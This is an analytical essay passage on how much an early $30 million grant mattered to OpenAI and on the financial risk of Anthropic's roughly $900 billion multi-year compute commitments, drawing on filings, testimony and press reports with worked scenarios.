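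In another email that month, which came out in an American antitrust case in 2024, Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates that he had at first dismissed the contests between AI labs to build the best game-playing program. He began to take the labs more seriously when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own version of BERT, a language model that Google had published in October 2018.

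Microsoft paid for people and a plan to scale, largely out of fear of Google. Results mattered mostly as proof that the people could carry out the plan. This helps Moskovitz's case, because Microsoft would probably have found a somewhat less impressive OpenAI useful too. The timing helps him less, because the fear that persuaded Scott came after BERT, and in March 2018 he had regarded OpenAI as a distraction. If OpenAI had needed money a year earlier, Microsoft would have been much less interested.

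It is hard to tell who else would have funded OpenAI. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the people he was talking to had an appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. Nadella testified that other potential investors had declined to invest (Quartz, 2026) and that Microsoft's return could just as easily have been zero (GeekWire). Both men had reason to exaggerate. Brockman was trying to keep Musk's support, and Nadella was explaining an investment on which Microsoft had once projected a $92 billion return.

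Testimony from another Microsoft witness suggests that Nadella was closer to the truth. Michael Wetter, who leads the company's corporate development, agreed that Microsoft had at one point supplied 98% of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit company. Microsoft invested about $13 billion in all. Even if all of that counted toward the 98%, everyone else had put in only about $265 million, roughly half of the $500 million Altman had set out to raise in 2018.

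### Whether the $30 million mattered

Other donors gave OpenAI about $103 million through 2020. With the urn's placeholder odds, that gives a 64% chance of a win, and another $30 million raises the chance to 74%. If Microsoft's $1 billion counted as money OpenAI already had, the gain from the extra $30 million would be almost nothing, but Microsoft invested only after seeing what OpenAI could do.

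Moskovitz expected that without the grant, OpenAI would only have had to raise money sooner. The filings allow a rough estimate of how much sooner. If Open Philanthropy paid on schedule, OpenAI had received $20 million of the grant by the end of 2018. The first $10 million would have covered about four months of spending in 2017, and the second a little over two months in 2018. Without the grant, OpenAI would have needed new money about half a year earlier or had to grow more slowly.

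The weakest part of his argument is the claim that OpenAI could have drawn on up to $1 billion from its original funders. Most of that money never came, and the donor who had promised to cover any shortfall stopped paying. A commenter in a later discussion similarly objected that Musk believed by 2018 that anything less than billions a year was pointless, so he had little reason to replace a missing $30 million. In reply, another commenter thought OpenAI would have become a capped-profit company earlier and raised the money from investors.

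That reply is hardest to defend for autumn 2017. Musk had stopped paying, Microsoft was unconvinced and the for-profit company didn't exist yet. OpenAI ended the year with $6.5 million, which probably included what was left of Open Philanthropy's first payment of $10 million. If OpenAI had spent just as much without that payment, it would have run out of cash before January.

Without the grant, OpenAI would have spent less. It could have hired fewer people or made the Dota experiments smaller, and Hoffman might have lent or given more. He had already helped once, and his foundation gave $5 million in each of 2017 and 2018, according to TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Funding Controversy*. Altman had also lent the charity $3.75 million, which he later forgave. Rich people who knew the founders well helped when OpenAI ran short, though in smaller amounts than the grant.

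One commenter guessed that staff who had come to OpenAI through effective altruism, the movement to which Open Philanthropy belonged, brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, and that the $30 million had very little effect by comparison. He did not think the grant was the reason most of them were there. The dates support him on two of the best-known. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who later helped to lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, were already at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy announced the grant. The grant may have encouraged others to apply, but nobody has published evidence of how many.

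The grant most likely spared OpenAI a hurried round of fundraising in 2018, when it had less to show and its eventual investor was not interested. It probably gave the lab a few more months of work at full size and a better bargaining position. That is a larger effect than Moskovitz acknowledged, but much smaller than many critics feared. He was right that OpenAI would have started anyway, but without the grant it might have broken up or joined Tesla in the winter of 2017. A rough guess of 5% or 10% for the chance of that is easier to defend than zero.

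The effect of a weaker OpenAI on the rest of the field is even harder to judge. Google already had the Transformer and published BERT four months after GPT, so it would probably have built large language models anyway. It might have been slower to sell them to the public.

Two records that have not come out in the lawsuit so far could reduce some of this uncertainty. The charity's monthly bank balances for late 2017 would show how close it came to running out of money. A list of the investors Altman approached in 2018, with their answers and the prices they offered, would show whether an earlier round was available and on what terms.

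## Whether today's spending can be committed before the revenue arrives

OpenAI began 2018 with a few weeks' cash, but it could cut most of its expenses. The largest labs now have far more money, but they have promised to spend several times that amount on computing capacity that suppliers will deliver over many years.

Outsiders know most about Anthropic's spending commitments, because a company has to describe its contracts before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC, the American stock-market regulator, on 26 October. The filing left the total of these commitments blank, but an amendment a week later put it at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the other new figures, which include revenue of $16.96 billion in the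 three months to the end of September and an operating loss (the loss from running the business itself) of $567 million.

At that quarterly rate, Anthropic would bring in about $68 billion a year, so the payments it has promised its suppliers equal about 13 years of revenue.

### When the bills fall due

The 13 years is less alarming than it sounds because the payments run until 2045. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion and gave the payment schedule, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

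| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

The commitments will therefore be hardest to meet from 2028 to 2030, when the average annual bill is about 1.7 times Anthropic's current revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reached a similar figure by a different method, estimating that the five deals with the largest stated amounts would cost $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered everything.

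About $213.8 billion of the total may never fall due, because it depends on contracts that allow termination or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). That leaves roughly $680 billion, or three-quarters, that Anthropic can't easily escape. The total excludes agreements without a fixed price, which National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reported could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion.

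Anthropic's contracts with the three big cloud companies are among the firmest, since it owes the minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, put those payments at about $276 billion, with roughly $121 billion due to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft.

### Customers have promised much less

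Anthropic's customers have promised it far less than it has promised its suppliers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, little more than 1% of its commitments to suppliers.

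Anthropic also depends on a few large customers, with the top five providing about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Financial Express. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reported that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Enforcing those terms would therefore reduce its revenue. These customers probably include rival labs that train their own models on Claude's answers.

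Anthropic has tried to narrow the gap by offering lower rates to businesses that sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. This makes its income steadier, but it earns less on each unit of use.

### What a late year costs

Suppose a lab with $20 billion of annual revenue signs a contract for $100 billion of compute a year, starting in two years. If its revenue triples each year, it will be earning $180 billion a year when the contract starts. If revenue doubles each year, it will be earning $80 billion. If revenue stays flat for a year and then triples, it will be earning $60 billion.

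The lab could be more cautious and buy $50 billion of compute instead, but then it might have to turn customers away. Suppose each dollar of compute can support at most $2 of revenue, which is close to the $2.08 that Anthropic earned per dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The lab then can't earn more than $100 billion, however many customers it has.

| What happens to demand | Revenue with enough compute | Left after paying for $100 billion of compute | Left after paying for $50 billion of compute |
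|---|---|---|---|
| Triples each year | $180 billion | $80 billion | $50 billion |
| Doubles each year | $80 billion | −$20 billion | $30 billion |
| Flat for a year, then triples | $60 billion | −$40 billion | $10 billion |

The table leaves out salaries and all other costs. Caution costs the lab $30 billion a year if growth is fast, and saves it $50 billion a year if growth is slow or late.

In the last row, the lab was wrong only about when its revenue would grow, not how fast. One more year of tripling would bring in the $180 billion it had expected, but it needs $40 billion to cover the gap until then. If it has that much in the bank, it can absorb the delay. Otherwise, it has to raise the money from investors just after missing its own forecast.

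### Why Amodei buys less than his forecasts would justify

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the same problem at the DealBook Summit in December 2025. According to EconoTimes, he said the company had to arrange capacity years before it knew how much revenue that capacity would produce. It would lose customers to competitors if it bought too little, and might be unable to pay if it bought too much.

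In February 2026 he gave Dwarkesh Patel an example. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and a lab that expected that growth to continue might order a trillion dollars of compute. If its revenue then came to $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. It would be ruined if its revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, or arrived a year late.

Amodei said at DealBook that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning one it expects to beat about nine times in ten. This is very cautious. If a lab bought just enough capacity for that scenario, it would have a 90% chance of using the last unit it bought. A lab that cared only about its average profit would stop there only if an idle unit lost about nine times as much as a busy one earned. In the example above, an idle dollar of compute loses $1 and a busy one earns $1, so such a lab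 would plan for its median forecast.

The extra caution is reasonable because a large enough loss ends the company, whereas a missed profit does not. The argument was also convenient for Amodei, since his main rival had announced much larger plans.

Reserving compute cautiously cost Anthropic money in 2026. When demand exceeded the capacity it had reserved, it bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term ones. It blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on this purchase and on a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. If the short-term price was one and a half times the long-term price (an invented figure), Anthropic would have paid about $3.3 billion for the same capacity under an earlier long-term contract and made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion. Anthropic had committed to too little compute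 for that quarter, so the loss is poor evidence that it had overcommitted.

### How long Anthropic could wait

Anthropic has far larger cash reserves than the lab in the example. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In November it sold shares to the public at $83 each, above its suggested range of $70 to $78. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Existing shareholders sold some of those shares, and about $79.4 billion went to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Six suppliers, including Nvidia and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

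These sums and the September balance total about $237 billion. Suppose Anthropic's revenue stays at $68 billion a year, and the company pays every commitment on schedule, buys no other compute and spends $20 billion a year on everything else. It would lose about $23 billion in the first year and $69 billion each year after, so its money would last about four years. If revenue fell to half the current rate, the money would last a little under three years.

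This rough calculation is too pessimistic about the contracts Anthropic could cancel, and too optimistic in assuming that a lab could keep its customers for four years without buying more compute. But it suggests that Anthropic could survive progress that came a year or two late, though not permanently weak demand, because it needs at least twice its current revenue to pay its bills from 2028 to 2030 without using its savings.

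### A good record with an uneven year in it

Anthropic's revenue far more than doubled in a year, from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same months of 2026, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. Much of the growth came from existing customers. For every $100 a group of customers spent a year earlier, the same group was spending about $900 by September, by the measure explained in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08, which Anthropic linked to having bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

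Anthropic's commitments have paid off so far, but this record is not evidence that anyone could predict its revenue. A company that plans around the 10th percentile of its revenue forecast should beat its plan nine times in ten, even if the forecast is very uncertain. A company that has to buy $5 billion of expensive compute at short notice did not predict its demand well, even a year or so ahead.

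Growth also changes quickly from one quarter to the next. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, Infobae reported. In dollars, the increase fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Zvi, judging from outside the company, thought Anthropic had struggled because customers disliked several of its models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive, though he also mentioned claims that usage is seasonal. He expected growth to recover with Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. If he is right, one or two disappointing models can slow a lab's growth within months, while its largest contracts last seven to ten years.

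Customers may also decide to spend less on AI altogether. In June Matt Rogers, the head of a company called Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). One executive's opinion is weak evidence, but Anthropic has been making its own models cheaper to use. It says a task costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, so a customer who switches has to run about 67% more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same revenue. That increase has come easily while demand exceeds supply, but it would be much harder to achieve if businesses had already automated most of the work they wanted to.

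A lab can also choose to delay progress. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns, and on the day of the listing Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. The fixed bills continue during a pause, and they would also continue after a failed training run, which the prospectus warns about too. At $117 billion a year, three months of commitments cost about $29 billion. Tom's Hardware estimated that at least two-thirds of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Halting all of that work for three months could leave about $19 billion of capacity without its planned use, although Anthropic could use some of it to serve customers.

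### OpenAI's plans

OpenAI has announced larger plans and published less about how it will pay for them. Sam Altman wrote in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030 and expected more than $280 billion in revenue that year. CNBC relied on unnamed sources, and both figures may have changed since.

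Spending $1.4 trillion evenly over eight years would come to $875 billion in five, so the shorter period explains only part of the difference between $1.4 trillion and $600 billion. OpenAI probably regarded some of the earlier total as a plan it could change. If the $600 billion covers 2026 to 2030, and OpenAI spends about $50 billion in 2026, as Epoch AI reported, it would have to spend an average of almost $140 billion a year after that.

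HSBC analysts estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI would need to find another $207 billion by 2030. They had to guess how many people would use its products and how much those users would pay, and a small change in either guess would change the estimate a lot.

OpenAI may need outside money sooner than Anthropic. Its losses deepened while Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, republished from the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI has also put off its stock-market listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Until it publishes a prospectus, outsiders can't tell how many of its commitments it could cancel.

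### Who pays if progress is late

If Anthropic's revenue fell short of expectations, its shareholders would lose money before anyone else. Anthropic doesn't have to repay them, so selling shares is a safer way to pay for uncertain growth than borrowing. But several of the largest shareholders are also suppliers. Amazon and Google each own stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and each has a contract to sell Anthropic more than $100 billion of cloud computing. They could lose money on both their shares and their contracts.

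Suppliers' willingness to sign is therefore weaker evidence of future demand than it looks, as with Nvidia's investment in Safe Superintelligence. In May 2026 the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also joined an Anthropic funding round, which Anthropic (2026) said would help it expand its compute. Lenders with nothing to sell seem more doubtful, since, according to Zvi, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade.

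The chipmaker Broadcom has taken on an unusually large share of the risk. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, summarising a Fortune article, described a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys Broadcom's equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom covers the difference.

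Suppose Anthropic defaults with $40 billion outstanding, and the used equipment sells for $12 billion. Broadcom guaranteed 72.5% of the $40 billion, or $29 billion, so it pays the $17 billion of that amount that the sale doesn't cover. The new company's lenders and owners lose the other $11 billion, unless they can recover some of it from Anthropic. Broadcom could lose up to about $43 billion if the equipment were nearly worthless.

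Under an earlier agreement, Anthropic can also pay up to $42 billion of its rent to Broadcom in convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the 9% annual interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and Broadcom may convert the notes at 85% of the shares' market price.

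This lets Anthropic postpone its bills, but the cost rises if revenue is late. After three years at 9%, $10 billion of notes would grow to $13.0 billion. At 13%, they would grow to $14.4 billion, and Broadcom could exchange them for shares worth $17.0 billion. Existing shareholders would bear that cost by owning a smaller share of the company.

Some of Anthropic's funding could also shrink if its revenue falls short. Google can make $30 billion of its promised investment depend on revenue targets. This protects Google, but if Anthropic missed the targets, it would have less money to pay for capacity it ordered when it expected to meet them.

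Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, told Fortune that suppliers' guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. If several labs were late with payments at once, Broadcom might have to pay on several guarantees just as its sales fell.

### Contract terms that limit the loss

The right to cancel protects a lab best. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. The payments would be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, but from March 2027 Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice. The notice period would cost about $9 billion, so Anthropic's unavoidable payments are much smaller than the $120.5 billion maximum.

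A contract that the supplier can cancel can also hurt the lab. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, noted that an earlier version of the contract, at $1.25 billion a month, let either side leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX develops its own models, so it might want the chips back just when Anthropic needed them most. A lab that wants capacity it can rely on has to accept some commitment in return.

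Staged delivery helps in a more limited way. Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they hand over capacity, and SpaceX charges different fees while it is still adding chips. The data-centre company TeraWulf will deliver a site in Kentucky in stages across 2027 and 2028, under a 20-year lease. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to pay for buildings before they are ready, but after that it has to pay even if it has too few customers. Venture capitalists who finance a startup in stages can refuse the next payment after a bad result. Anthropic can't do this under its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which it can cancel only if the supplier seriously breaches them.

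If the lab in the worked example could cancel half of its $100 billion order after the flat first year, it would have a surplus of $10 billion instead of a shortfall of $40 billion. It would pay extra for the right to cancel, but even a fee of several billion dollars would be cheap compared with raising $40 billion from worried investors.

A lab might also rent spare capacity to others, if its contracts allow it. If the same lab sublet half of its compute for 60% of what it pays, it would recover $30 billion and reduce its shortfall to $10 billion. The amount recovered would depend on the chips. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA said Google's specialised chips, which Broadcom produces, would be harder to re-lease than Nvidia's because fewer companies can use them.

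The reason for the delay matters even more. If only one lab has trained a weak model, its rivals are probably short of compute and will pay well for its spare chips. If progress has slowed across the field, every lab will have chips to spare and the price will fall, perhaps to well below 60 cents. Subletting therefore protects a lab against its own bad luck much better than against a forecast that the whole industry got wrong.
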